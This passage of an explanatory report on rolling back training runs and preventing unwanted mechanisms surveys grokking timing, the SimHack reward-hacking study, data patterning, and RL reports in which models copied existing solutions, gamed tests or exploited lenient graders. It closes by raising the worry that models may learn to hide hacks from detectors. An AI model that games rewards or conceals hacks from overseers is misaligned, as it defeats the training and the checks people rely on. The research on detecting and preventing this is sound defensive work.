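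A network can fit the training sums by memorizing them, but that doesn't help with the others. It can also learn a rule that works for all of them. The rule places each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\theta_a = 2\pi k a / 97$, for some whole number $k$. Adding two angles automatically wraps around after a full turn, as the clock does, and the network can compute the result from separate sines and cosines:

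$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

In *Grokking vs. Learning*, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks on arithmetic modulo 113 and found that each neuron mostly handled the sine and cosine for a single value of $k$.

In grokking, a network memorizes its training examples before it learns to handle new ones. In Power and colleagues' most dramatic example, division modulo 97, the network got nearly all its training examples right in under 1,000 steps but needed almost a million to do as well on examples it hadn't been trained on. It showed very little progress on those before step 100,000, so anyone who stopped training at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorize.

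Training on less data can delay generalization without preventing it. On another task, combining rearrangements of five objects, Power and colleagues trained networks on 25–30% of the table of possible combinations. In that range, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%, but the networks still eventually reached 100% accuracy.

The late structure in these experiments is a rule that developers would want, but unwanted changes can also arrive late. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", in which a network that has already generalized gets worse on new examples as training continues. The phases came in the same order for every seed examined, though the step at which the decline began varied modestly.

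### How much onset varies

This variation is commonly expressed as the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained small networks on modular arithmetic under 384 combinations of settings and repeated 10 of them with five seeds each. The onset was the first step with over 95% accuracy on new examples. The median coefficient of variation was 8%. The reported maximum was 18%, from a setting near the boundary of grokking, where chance can determine whether a network groks within the 150,000-step limit.

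The 18% doesn't match the table of results, which lists a coefficient of variation of 68% for one setting, where only four of the five runs grokked. The mean onset in that setting was just 350 steps, so 68% is a standard deviation of only 238 steps. One of the slow settings had a coefficient of 13.6% but a standard deviation of about 1,500 steps. All of these figures are rough because each setting had only five seeds.

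Other experiments found more variation. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), ten networks with about 12,000 weights each learned to add on a 10-hour clock, and grokking began anywhere from about epoch 320 to epoch 760 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). In some conditions, a different seed or numerical environment was enough to change whether a run grokked. A re-run that differs only in rounding could therefore appear free of an unwanted structure that the original run learned, at least in networks this sensitive to small changes.

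Onset times can also fall into separate clusters. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with 40 seeds. They recorded 14 statistics of the weights throughout training, such as their average size, and fitted a model that sorts each moment of training into one of a few states. The runs left the first state in three ways:

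| First move | Runs | Mean epoch of generalization |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the final state | 2 | 1,810 |
| To an intermediate state | 34 | 2,950 |
| To a different intermediate state | 4 | 5,450 |

The differences between these three means alone give a coefficient of variation of about 26%. The paths split soon after the network memorized its training data, according to how much the weights shrank then. Image classifiers with the usual stabilizing components all took the same path, but split into fast and slow groups when Hu and colleagues removed those components.

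### Runs that end too soon

A network that has not grokked by the end of an experiment might have done so with more training. Manning-Coe and colleagues also trained networks to classify snapshots of the Ising model, a grid of magnets that point up or down. The magnets mostly align at low temperatures and are disordered at high ones, and the network has to identify which phase a snapshot shows. The researchers trained ten seeds per setting for 100,000 epochs, and one seed persistently failed to grok when the initial weights were large. On modular addition, every seed reached 100% accuracy. The experiment doesn't show whether the failed Ising seed was stuck for good or just very slow.

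*A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (Manir and Rupa, 2026) labels a run "did not grok" if it fails to grok within the step limit, and leaves it out of the mean delay. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, also leave such runs out of their average times. Excluding them makes typical onsets look earlier and less variable than they are, because the slowest runs are the most likely to miss the limit. A developer who used such an average to decide how long to watch a re-run would stop too early.

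Kataria partly avoids the problem with a method from survival analysis that treats a run that had not grokked by step 150,000 as grokking at some later step. In the fitted model, the chance that a network groks at the next step, if it hasn't already, rises slightly as training goes on. But the model uses a Weibull distribution, in which every network eventually groks, so it can't show whether some never would.

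### Moving the onset from a saved state

All these comparisons use fresh starts, but Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, branched runs from complete saved states, including the optimizer state, after the networks had fitted their training data but before they generalized. In each branch they slightly raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later the branch generalized. They did this 239,260 times, across 70 original runs and three tasks. The main task was to decide whether two numbers have the same parity.

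In one run on that task, the network fitted its training data by epoch 375 and generalized at about epoch 9,600. Changes to weight decay before about epoch 5,000 shifted the onset of generalization in no consistent order. From roughly epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onwards, more weight decay made the network generalize earlier, less made it generalize later, and larger changes had larger effects. Accuracy on new examples was still no better than guessing at that point, and the largest change was only 5% of the normal weight decay.

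Lin and Wang also measured the loss barrier between each branch and the original run, taking each network at the point where it first reached 95% accuracy. For late changes, the barrier fell almost to zero, but the shifts in timing remained. So even after it is settled which region of low loss a run will reach, changes can still affect when it gets there. If this were true of the coding model's re-run, a clean test at step 10,000 might reflect only a small delay.

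These changes were deliberate, so the shifts don't measure how much onset would vary in an ordinary re-run from the same state. The runs on the main task were also unusual. Of the 1,000 networks that Lin and Wang screened, only 177 had at least 95% accuracy on new examples when training ended at epoch 10,000. They selected runs with a long wait followed by a sharp rise, and studied 30 of them. Nobody knows how many of the other 823 networks would have reached that accuracy with more training.

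Whether developers can get early warning of a late structure seems to depend on the task. Manning-Coe and colleagues could measure progress inside networks learning modular addition before their accuracy improved, but found no such sign in the Ising networks. In Lin and Wang's main task, a standard measure of hidden progress moved only about 50 epochs before the loss on new examples did. The response to weight decay became orderly thousands of epochs earlier, but measuring it requires training every branch until it generalizes, so it can't serve as an early warning.

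*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) tried to predict when grokking would begin from a statistic of the network's internal state. The fitted formula explained about 54% of the variation in timing. In a network with a different design, the statistic fell well below the supposed threshold but grokking never followed, so such a sign can also be a false alarm.

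### When half the attempts cheat

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) provide the closest match to the coding model. In *SimHack*, they studied the onset of *reward hacking*, which is earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, language models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, on programming puzzles with deliberately flawed scoring. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a testing function without showing it, and the model could write its own, easier version. In the rest, a program could pass by reproducing the example answers printed in the puzzle. An attempt earned 0.5 points if the program compiled and 3 more if it passed either the full tests or the flawed check, so a successful hack earned as much as a real solution.

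With $H_t$ for the share of sampled attempts that hack at step $t$, the onset is the first step at which at least half do:

$$t_{50} = \min\{t : H_t \geq 0.5\}$$

The experiment covered 325 runs under 33 recipes, with more than 19.3 million attempts. A recipe specified the starting model, the order of the puzzles, the learning rate and the number of attempts per puzzle.

Deng and colleagues trained the 4B model ten times with each of eight recipes. The ten runs started from the same model and used the same order of puzzles, but their seeds differed, so the model made different attempts at the puzzles. The runs are much like re-runs after a rollback to the start of reinforcement learning. Deng and colleagues repeatedly split each set of ten into two groups of five and compared the groups' median onsets, which differed by 23.5% on average. If the onsets are roughly normally distributed, that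 gap implies a coefficient of variation of about 40% for single runs, five times Kataria's median for grokking.

The gap varied between recipes, from 9% when the easiest puzzles came first to 45% when the puzzles most prone to hacking came last. It was exactly zero for a recipe with a lower learning rate, probably because most or all of those runs ended before hacking took over, and a run that never reaches the threshold counts as reaching it at the last step.

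One might expect a model that hacks more often before training to reach the threshold sooner. But Deng and colleagues found a case where the model with the higher initial rate took longer, and the same starting model had very different onsets under different recipes. Several things besides the initial rate affect how fast hacking spreads:

- **Whether a hack turns up at all.** If 1% of attempts at a puzzle hack, the chance of at least one hack is 15% with 16 attempts and 47% with 64. In the experiments, more attempts per puzzle could indeed bring an earlier onset.
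- **What the other attempts earn.** The training method compares each attempt with others at the same puzzle, so a hack gains most where honest attempts fail, as on the tasks that are too hard for the coding model. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is why an easy-first order led to early hacking, since it leaves the hard puzzles, where honest solutions are rare, together at the end.
- **How well a hack transfers.** Rewarding a hack on one puzzle can make hacking more likely on others, and some puzzles have much more influence than others. In the runs where a program could pass on the printed examples, programs that were simply wrong were common at first and plain copying of the answers was much rarer, but copying was what eventually took over.

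SimHack itself is a simulator built on these ideas. For each puzzle it keeps the probabilities of a correct attempt, a hack and anything else. At each step it draws a batch of attempts $B_t$ and updates the table of probabilities $S_t$:

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t) \odot S_t + \beta(B_t)$$

The term $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, entry by entry, and $\beta$ adds new ones, including those that spread from other puzzles. Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the small model and used it to predict the onset for the larger model under the eight recipes. Its predicted medians were off by 11.3% on average, about half the error from estimating the median with five real runs of the same recipe. Runs vary so much that five give a poor estimate of the median, whereas the simulator could produce 100 for each recipe with little compute.

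### A delay with the loopholes still open

The simulator also helped find a better order for the puzzles. Deng and colleagues designed several orders by hand, chose the four that looked best in simulation, and ran real training with them. Hacking became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. Before that point, accuracy counting only honest solutions was 4.7% higher in relative terms.

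The new orders delayed hacking, but the loopholes were still there and a hack still earned full reward. The extra time was not necessarily free of hacking, because nearly half of all attempts could be hacks before a run reached the threshold. The ordinary orders also included the easy-first one, which led to hacking sooner than many others, so the gain over a random order may be smaller.

Even so, a delay could help developers who need only a little more training. If a new order doubled the 2,000 steps that the coding model took to develop its mechanism after the checkpoint, the mechanism would appear at step 12,000. A run due to end at step 11,500 would finish before then, but one that must reach step 20,000 would still develop the mechanism unless the developers also closed the loophole.

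### How long to keep watching

Suppose the onset of the coding model's mechanism is roughly normal, with a mean of 10,000 steps and a standard deviation of 800, which is Kataria's median of 8%. If the mechanism always forms eventually, the chance that a re-run is still clean at step $T$ is

$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T - 10{,}000}{800}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. At step 10,500 the chance is about 27%, so a clean result there is weak evidence that the mechanism will stay away. At step 11,600, two standard deviations past the mean, it is about 2%.

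The answer depends heavily on the spread:

| Standard deviation of onset | Chance of being clean at step 10,500 | Chance of being clean at step 11,600 | Step at which the chance falls to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 (8%) | 27% | 2% | 11,600 |
| 1,800 (18%) | 39% | 19% | 13,600 |
| 4,000 (40%) | 45% | 34% | 18,000 |

If the spread were like the one estimated from the reward-hacking runs, the developers would have to train for 8,000 steps past the usual onset to get the same assurance that 1,600 steps give in the first row.

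They would also need to know the mean onset, but one discarded run gives only one onset. If the mechanism formed at step 10,000 in that run and they know nothing else about its timing, the uncertainty about the mean adds to the variation in the re-run. With a standard deviation of 800 steps, the chance of a clean result is about 33% at step 10,500 and 8% at step 11,600.

A normal curve can also badly underestimate how often onset is late. A curve fitted to the three groups in Hu and colleagues' experiment would put about 0.2% of runs beyond epoch 5,450, but 4 of the 40 runs (10%) took a path whose average onset was that late.

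Most of these spreads come from fresh starts, and a re-run from step 8,000 shares most of its history with the original. For an onset $X$ and a checkpoint $c$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = E[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid c)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[X \mid c])$$

The first term, the average variance among runs from the same checkpoint, cannot exceed the variance among fresh starts. If the shared history halved the standard deviation to 400 steps and left the mean at 10,000, the chance of a clean result at step 10,500 would fall from 27% to 11%. But the limit applies only to the average across checkpoints, and runs from a checkpoint saved just before training splits into fast and slow paths could vary more than fresh starts do. The developers would have to branch several runs from their own checkpoint to find out.

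## Changing the training data before the second run

Developers who don't want to leave the second run to chance can change the data first. The smallest change is to reorder it, which helps only if chance could still affect the outcome after step 8,000.

Reshuffling is attractive mainly because developers can repeat it. If the unwanted structure re-forms with probability $p$ in a re-run from the checkpoint, and each new data order is drawn independently, the chance that at least one of $k$ re-runs stays clean is $1 - p^k$. For four re-runs, that chance is 94% if $p = 0.5$ and 8% if $p = 0.98$.

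Repeated reshuffling might be worth trying against BERT's shortcut, which varied a great deal between fine-tuning runs. But when Wang and colleagues trained their 3-million-weight language model from four seeds, induction heads formed every time, even though both the initial weights and the order of the batches changed. Reshuffling after a rollback changes only the order, because the weights come from the checkpoint, so it would be even less likely to prevent the heads.

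Developers have to change the data to prevent a structure that the objective favours. The coding model's developers could drop the tasks it cannot solve honestly, because only gaming the tests earns reward on them. But few unwanted structures come so clearly from one group of examples. Wang and Murfet propose a method called *patterning* for calculating which examples matter.

### Susceptibility

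The calculation starts from a trained network and a hypothetical large collection of copies, each with its weights moved slightly at random. Copies with a low overall loss are the most common. Each copy has a value of some internal measure $\phi$. For an attention head, Wang and Murfet use the rise in loss when only that head's weights move. They try to control $\mu$, the average of $\phi$ over the collection.

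Now give one training example slightly more weight. Copies that do badly on it become rarer in the collection, so $\mu$ shifts. The *susceptibility* is the rate of this shift. Nobody has to retrain the network to estimate it, because it equals a covariance within the original collection:

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\; \ell(w) - L(w)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $L$ is the average loss over the data. If copies with a high $\phi$ tend to have unusually high loss on the example, the covariance is positive. Giving the example more weight then makes those copies rarer and lowers $\mu$, which is why there is a minus sign.

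With several internal measures and many examples, the susceptibilities form a table with one row for each measure and one column for each example. For a small change $dh$ in the examples' weights, and leaving out a constant factor, the measures change by

$$d\mu = \chi \, dh$$

Interpretability researchers can use this equation to learn which examples a component responds to. Wang and Murfet run it backwards. They choose the change in the measures that they want and solve for the data:

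$$dh = \chi^{\dagger} d\mu$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ picks the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect. If a single measure has a susceptibility of 3 to one kind of example and 1 to another, adding 1/3 to the weight of the first kind alone, or 1 to the weight of the second alone, would raise the measure by 1. The smallest change, by the sum of squares, adds 0.3 to the first weight and 0.1 to the second. Some targets are unattainable because no reweighting of the available examples moves the measures in that direction. The equations are also exact only for very small changes, whereas a useful intervention may have to be large.

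### Blocking the induction heads

Wang and Murfet first tried this on the 3-million-weight model. An induction head works with heads in the layer below. Given the text "the cat … the", the lower heads supply information about which token came before each position. The induction head uses this information to find the token that followed "the" last time, and raises the probability of "cat".

Each token in the training text has 16 susceptibilities, one for each attention head in the model. The second most important pattern in these numbers roughly separates tokens that continue a repeated sequence from word endings. It also separates the induction heads and their partners from the other heads. The inversion was therefore simple, because the best way to strengthen or weaken the induction heads and their partners was to reweight tokens along that one pattern. Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss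 on the most strongly repetitive tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models with each multiplier. With a multiplier of 0, the tokens stayed in the text but added nothing to the loss.

| Multiplier | Induction heads |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost entirely prevented |
| 1 | Formed as usual, typically one head and sometimes two |
| 2 | Formed sooner |
| 4 | Formed sooner and more strongly, often three heads |

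So changing the content of the training data prevented a structure that had formed under every data order tried. But induction heads are useful, and preventing them hurt performance. In a comparison of one model per multiplier, the model trained with a multiplier of 0 had the highest loss on the original data, and the unmodified model had the lowest. The multiplier of 0 also changed how the model's heads responded to numbers, opening brackets and parts of words. If an unwanted structure contributes as much to ordinary performance as induction heads do, developers can expect to lose some performance by preventing it.

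The calculation may not always be necessary. Wang and Murfet also chose a change based only on what the model's spacing fin contains. They replaced every run of consecutive spaces in the training text with a single space, and the fin broke up. The model did slightly worse than the unmodified one on the original text but about as well on text without such runs, so the change probably harmed little besides the handling of spaces. When they replaced some closing curly brackets with long runs of closing curly brackets, a similar fin grew for brackets.

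Choosing the induction tokens by calculation took about 500 times as much compute as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models, because the compute needed for training grows faster with model size than the compute needed to measure susceptibilities.

### Making one solution more complex

The induction experiment changed how much the data favoured a single skill. The bracket task is harder to influence because Equal-Count and Nested both fit every training string perfectly. Wang and Murfet therefore targeted the *local learning coefficient* $\lambda$, the measure of complexity that in theory determines which of two equally good fits training favours.

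Near a solution, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ falls, where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an example with two weights and the loss $(u+v)^2$. The loss stays below $\epsilon$ inside a strip along the line $u = -v$, and the strip's area shrinks like $\epsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. If the loss were $u^2 + v^2$ instead, both weights would have to be near zero. The settings with loss below $\epsilon$ would fill a disc with area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda$ would be 1.

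In Bayesian statistics, after $n$ examples, the probability of a weight setting whose average loss is $\epsilon$ above the minimum falls by a factor of $e^{-n\epsilon}$. Only settings within about $1/n$ of the minimum remain plausible, and their volume is about $(1/n)^{\lambda}$, so the solution with the lower $\lambda$ is more probable. After 10,000 examples, the strip would be about 100 times as probable as the disc, ignoring constants.

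This preference decides the outcome only when the losses are nearly equal. To leading order, the log odds of solution $A$ over solution $B$ are

$$n \,(L_B - L_A) + (\lambda_B - \lambda_A) \log n$$

For the 200,000 strings in the bracket data, a difference of 1 in $\lambda$ contributes about 12 to the log odds. A loss difference of 0.0001 contributes 20, which would outweigh it.

Changing the data changes $\lambda$ for each solution. To discourage a rule, Wang and Murfet looked for strings that would raise its coefficient more than the other rule's. They measured the susceptibility of 1,024 strings in 30 trained networks and compared the three that followed Nested most closely with the three that followed it least. Two kinds of string stood out:

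- **Almost nested** strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end, like "(())))". More of them should make Nested more complex.
- **Almost equal** strings have two more brackets of one type than of the other, and closing brackets tend to run ahead of opening ones, as in "))()". More of them should make Equal-Count more complex.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them does not show which rule is right. Wang and Murfet built one dataset for each kind of string, replacing other rejected strings with more of that kind, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

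| Training data | Mean accuracy on strings that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| Extra almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| Extra almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

With extra almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count, so adding these strings would have worked very well if Nested had been the unwanted rule. Extra almost-equal strings would have been much less effective against Equal-Count, which many networks still learned. Wang and Murfet think the difference comes from how common the strings already were. In 100,000 random strings, about 500 are almost nested and 3,700 almost equal, so adding almost-nested strings changes the training data more.

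They also checked whether the coefficients had changed as planned. The almost-nested strings did what was intended, raising $\lambda$ for networks that followed Nested and hardly changing it for those that followed Equal-Count. The almost-equal strings were meant to raise $\lambda$ for networks that followed Equal-Count, but it fell in all the networks, and most in those that followed Nested. The balance still shifted towards Nested, but because Nested had become simpler. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change to the data was too large for equations that assume tiny changes. Because the second dataset worked by an unintended mechanism, it is weaker evidence that the method can predict the effect of a data change.

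The method also required networks that had already learned each rule. The developers at step 10,000 have a network with the unwanted mechanism, but they may have no comparable network without it. If they know which inputs expose the unwanted rule, a more direct fix is to add some of those inputs to the training data with the right answers, so that the rule no longer fits the data. Patterning would be most valuable when nobody can produce such inputs.

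### Whether gradient descent follows the theory

The reasoning about $\lambda$ applies to real training only if gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the Bayesian calculation favours, which Wang and Murfet assume but cannot prove. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) likewise describes applying the theory to networks trained step by step as a proposed extension. All 100 networks learned Equal-Count, which is evidence for the assumption in one small task.

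The assumption may be riskier after a rollback. The Bayesian calculation does not depend on how the network got to its current state, but a re-run starts from the weights at step 8,000. If those weights lie deep in the region of the unwanted solution, making that solution more complex may not be enough to move the network out of it.

The coefficient is also hard to measure in large models. Ji and colleagues found that for language models with around a billion weights, the usual way of estimating it moves each weight by several times its own size, which changes the model's predictions. Restraining the movement enough to preserve the predictions makes the estimate reflect only the restraint. Using a more careful method, they tracked every attention head and other component of Pythia-1B through training. They compared how steeply the loss rose when they moved a component's weights with how much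 that component contributed to matching brackets. The two measures tended to change together, with a median correlation of 0.51, but largely because both followed a trend shared across the whole model. Developers would need a more specific signal to target one mechanism.

### When one example in two hundred decides the rule

Much simpler changes to the data can also determine which of two rules a network learns. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which appeared in 2025 as *Data Drives Unstable Hierarchical Generalization in LMs*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis used the same task as Zhao and colleagues, turning statements into questions. They call the correct rule *hierarchical* and the cruder one, which moves the first auxiliary verb, *linear*. The networks also learned to copy statements word for word, and Qin and colleagues varied only the sentences in the copying task.

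The rule the networks learned for questions depended on whether the statements they copied had a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are on the table". Linguists call this center embedding. Linking each verb to the nearest noun works poorly on such sentences. When none of the copied statements were center-embedded, none of the 50 networks, each trained from a different random seed, learned the hierarchical rule for questions. When all of them were, the networks strongly favoured that rule. In both cases, every network scored 100% on familiar questions.

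Changing a small share of the training data had a large effect on which rule the networks learned. When 1% of the copied statements (500 sentences in a training set of 100,000 examples) had their clauses at the end instead of in the middle, the networks became markedly less likely to learn the hierarchical rule. When 99% of the statements were of this simpler kind, the networks consistently learned the linear rule. When the remaining 1%, which were center-embedded, were also removed, the networks learned neither rule and were about as accurate as random guessing.

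None of these 500 sentences was a question. The source of an unwanted rule can therefore be in a part of the data where the rule never appears, so the coding model's developers could search every coding task without finding that source.

Partial changes can also make the outcome less predictable. With 10% of the simpler statements in the mix, some networks settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and the rest never settled. In those that never settled, accuracy on unfamiliar questions kept swinging while accuracy on familiar ones stayed perfect. Qin and colleagues found the same instability when the copied statements had between about 5 and 20 distinct grammatical structures. With fewer than 5, the networks memorized the structures, and with 50 or more they reliably settled on a rule. So if developers remove most but not all of the examples behind a structure, its return may go from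 certain to uncertain. Testing such a run at only one step might also measure accuracy during a temporary swing.

### Retraining a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) report the largest test of patterning so far in *Patterning in Practice*. They worked on a reward model, a network that guides a chatbot's training by scoring its answers. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers even when a plainer one is better. The researchers trained one from Gemma 2 9B Instruct, a chat model with 9 billion parameters, on 74,508 pairs of answers in which one answer was marked as preferred. They measured the susceptibilities, calculated a new weight for each pair, and trained again from the original chat model. In effect, they rolled back to the start of fine-tuning and re-ran it with reweighted data.

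On test pairs where the worse answer was longer or more heavily formatted, average accuracy over five seeds rose from 42.4% to 56.6%. On pairs where the better answer had that style, it fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The gap between the two kinds of pair shrank from 45 points to 17, so the preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers became much weaker but did not disappear. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

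The retraining also lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 52.2% on one group of test pairs, in which the request was harmless, a chatbot should answer instead of refusing, and style favoured the better answer. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced most of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer had beaten a short refusal. The calculation had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27, apparently in large part because the preferred answers were so much longer. Restoring their weights to 1 and training again reduced the drop from 44 points to 13, and the model kept its improvement on the difficult pairs.

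This success took a lot of tuning. The theory assumes small changes to the weights, but these changes were large. About 5% of the new weights were negative, and for those the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers. They chose the target and the strength of the change by trying several, and they judged the results partly on the benchmark that had defined the target. They think the theory gives the direction of the change, but that its size has to be found by experiment.

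Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of GPU time, but the data weights calculated for the 9-billion-parameter model worked about as well when the researchers used them to train Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. On the difficult pairs, accuracy rose by 16.0 and 13.6 points, respectively. For a Llama model of similar size to the original, it rose by only 2.8 points. Developers might therefore save much of the computation by working out a data change on a smaller model from the same family before re-training the large one.

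### Crediting the right change

If a structure does not return after the training data is changed, the intended part of the change may not be the reason. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter chat model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again. The first phase produced emergent misalignment, and the second removed it almost immediately. The misalignment did not return in the third phase, as if the safe advice had made the model resistant to it.

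But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened the safe answers to match and repeated the experiment, the misalignment returned in the third phase. The apparent lasting effect of safe content had depended on the length of the answers. The researchers never rolled the model back to an earlier checkpoint, so it entered the third phase with whatever the first two had left in it. Still, after a rollback it would be just as easy to attribute an effect of answer length to the content of the new data.

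A control run would help to show whether removing the suspected data kept the unwanted mechanism from returning. Suppose a coding model's developers remove 3,000 tasks that they suspect of encouraging test-gaming. They could also train from the same checkpoint with 3,000 other tasks removed, chosen at random from tasks of similar length and difficulty. If the mechanism does not return in either run, removing the suspected tasks was probably not the reason.

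### Changing the data partway through

Wang and Murfet and Qin and colleagues all altered the data from the first step of training. The reward model trained on its new weights from the first step of fine-tuning. Nobody in these experiments restored a checkpoint from the middle of a run and continued with different data. Wang and Murfet suggest that altering the data for a short critical period might be enough, after which ordinary training would finish what the altered data had started, but they have not tested this.

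Experiments could start with the 3-million-weight model, which takes little compute to train. Its induction heads are in place by about step 17,500. One could save checkpoints before, during and after their formation, then continue training from each with zero weight on the repetitive tokens to find how late the change can still prevent the heads from forming.

Suppose the coding model's developers drop every task with tests that can be gamed and resume from step 8,000. An early form of the mechanism in that checkpoint will no longer earn reward, but the remaining tasks may never trigger it. In that case it wouldn't lower reward either, and training would be unlikely to remove it. The developers may therefore also need to resume from an earlier checkpoint, saved before the mechanism began to form.

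## Changing the reward, the settings or the stopping point

Developers who keep the training data can still change the reward so that it no longer reinforces the unwanted structure, change the training settings to make the structure less likely to develop, or end the run before it forms.

### Why an open loophole tends to be found again

In reinforcement learning, a model makes so many attempts that even a very rare exploit will probably turn up again in a re-run. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes training steps with 1,568 tasks and 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts per step. If one attempt in 100,000 found an exploit, the chance of at least one such attempt would be 22% in one step and 99.9% over 30 steps.

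The exploit then spreads if it earns more than the alternatives. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Maco-RL*, trained models with 27 billion weights on coding, terminal and office tasks. For $m$ attempts at one task with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_m$, their method gives attempt $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{m-1} \sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Training makes everything the model wrote in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An exploit that earns 1 has an advantage of 1 if the seven honest attempts all earn 0, and an advantage of 0 if they all earn 1 as well.

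As in SimHack, exploits gain most on hard tasks. In one early run, the model copied existing solutions left in the task environment, for example from build folders and package caches. It copied in 12.3% of its attempts at building new software features, but those attempts made up 42.8% of the ones that earned any reward. Honest successes were rare because the tasks were hard. The model used to screen them had failed all eight attempts at about 82% of them.

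### Three rollbacks and three repairs

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also rolled a run back three times after its reward collapsed, changing the training each time. The collapses occurred on office tasks, where the model handles email, calendars and documents by calling software tools. Another language model helped score the attempts and gave too much credit to those with malformed calls, which the software could not read. At step 93, one attempt earned full reward even though the software rejected 90 calls over 144 turns. By step 95, all 256 office attempts used for training contained rejected calls, and the reward soon collapsed.

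| Rollback to step | Change, added to any earlier ones | Steps until collapse without the change | Steps until collapse with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Deduct 0.1 for each malformed call | 27 | 76 |
| 130 | Halve the token limit and cut the turn limit from 150 to 50 | 16 | 57 |
| 170 | End the attempt with zero reward at the first malformed call | 17 | None in 100 steps |

The 0.1 deduction may not have been enough because an attempt with a malformed call could still have a positive advantage. Suppose an attempt includes one malformed call but completes its task, earning 0.9, while the other seven attempts average 0.3. Its advantage is 0.6, so training strengthens everything in the attempt, including the malformed call. Under the last rule, the same attempt earns 0 and its advantage is −0.3.

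The checkpoint at step 170 was only 17 steps before a collapse, but it was early enough to roll back to once malformed calls stopped earning reward. A late checkpoint may be less of a problem when the new reward directly discourages the unwanted habit, because training can then remove an early form of the habit that the checkpoint already has.

It is uncertain how much the changes helped, because the developers didn't re-run the training without them. They rolled back only after a collapse, so the times to collapse without the change come only from stretches of training that did collapse. An unchanged re-run might have lasted longer by chance. The first two changes also seemed to work for more than 50 steps before the collapse returned, so 100 stable steps are encouraging but don't show that it won't return again.

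### Searching for loopholes before the run

The most direct way to stop rewarding an exploit is to remove it from the tasks. In Xiaomi's early experiments, models asked to repair a software project sometimes installed a newer release and copied the fix from it. *MiMo-V2.6* describes how Xiaomi's team removed such answers from the environments by deleting build logs, leftover patches and later entries in each project's history, and by blocking access to outside copies of the software.

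They then had a separate "hack agent" search the prepared environments for ways to cheat. They gave it examples of known exploits, but it also found many that they had never seen in training. They reran it after each round of repairs until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

The team also tried to make the model less likely to attempt exploits. They collected examples of its cheating and rewrote them to show the model recognizing its faulty reasoning, correcting itself and returning to the task. They added these examples to mid-training, a stage before reinforcement learning, and found that the model's alignment improved, but they don't say by how much. A developer who rolled back only to a checkpoint partway through reinforcement learning would have to add such examples at that point, where they might work less well.

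During the final run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts for both models, though 2% of 25,000 attempts would still be 500 hacks per step. This rate reflects the combined effects of the cleaned environments, the corrective examples and a rule that gave confirmed hacks zero reward. Measuring how much each contributed would require comparison runs that left out one measure at a time. The model being trained also keeps changing and may find exploits that the hack agent missed, so Xiaomi's team kept auditing attempts and repairing environments throughout the run.

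### Breaking a tie between passing solutions

When honest code and test-gaming code earn the same reward, a finer-grained reward can distinguish them. For part of its coding data, *MiMo-V2.6* uses a grading agent that compares all the attempts at a task and ranks the passing ones by quality, so that better solutions receive more of the positive advantage.

Suppose two of four attempts pass. The group's average reward is 0.5, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 0.5. If the grader gives the worse one a quality factor of one half, the method reduces its advantage to 0.25, then scales both advantages up so that they again add up to 1. The better attempt ends with 0.67 and the worse one with 0.33.

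Xiaomi's team compared coding runs with and without this grading. In audits, models trained without it increasingly wrote code that ignored errors, relaxed checks or changed settings specifically for the evaluation, while models trained with it tended to make smaller, more precise changes. The audits suggest that changing how the reward is split among passing solutions can affect which habits form, although the team did not publish counts.

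### A detector in the reward

The same grading agent also detects hacks, and an attempt it confirms as a hack gets no reward. The usual objection is that training may teach the model to hide its hacks rather than stop hacking.

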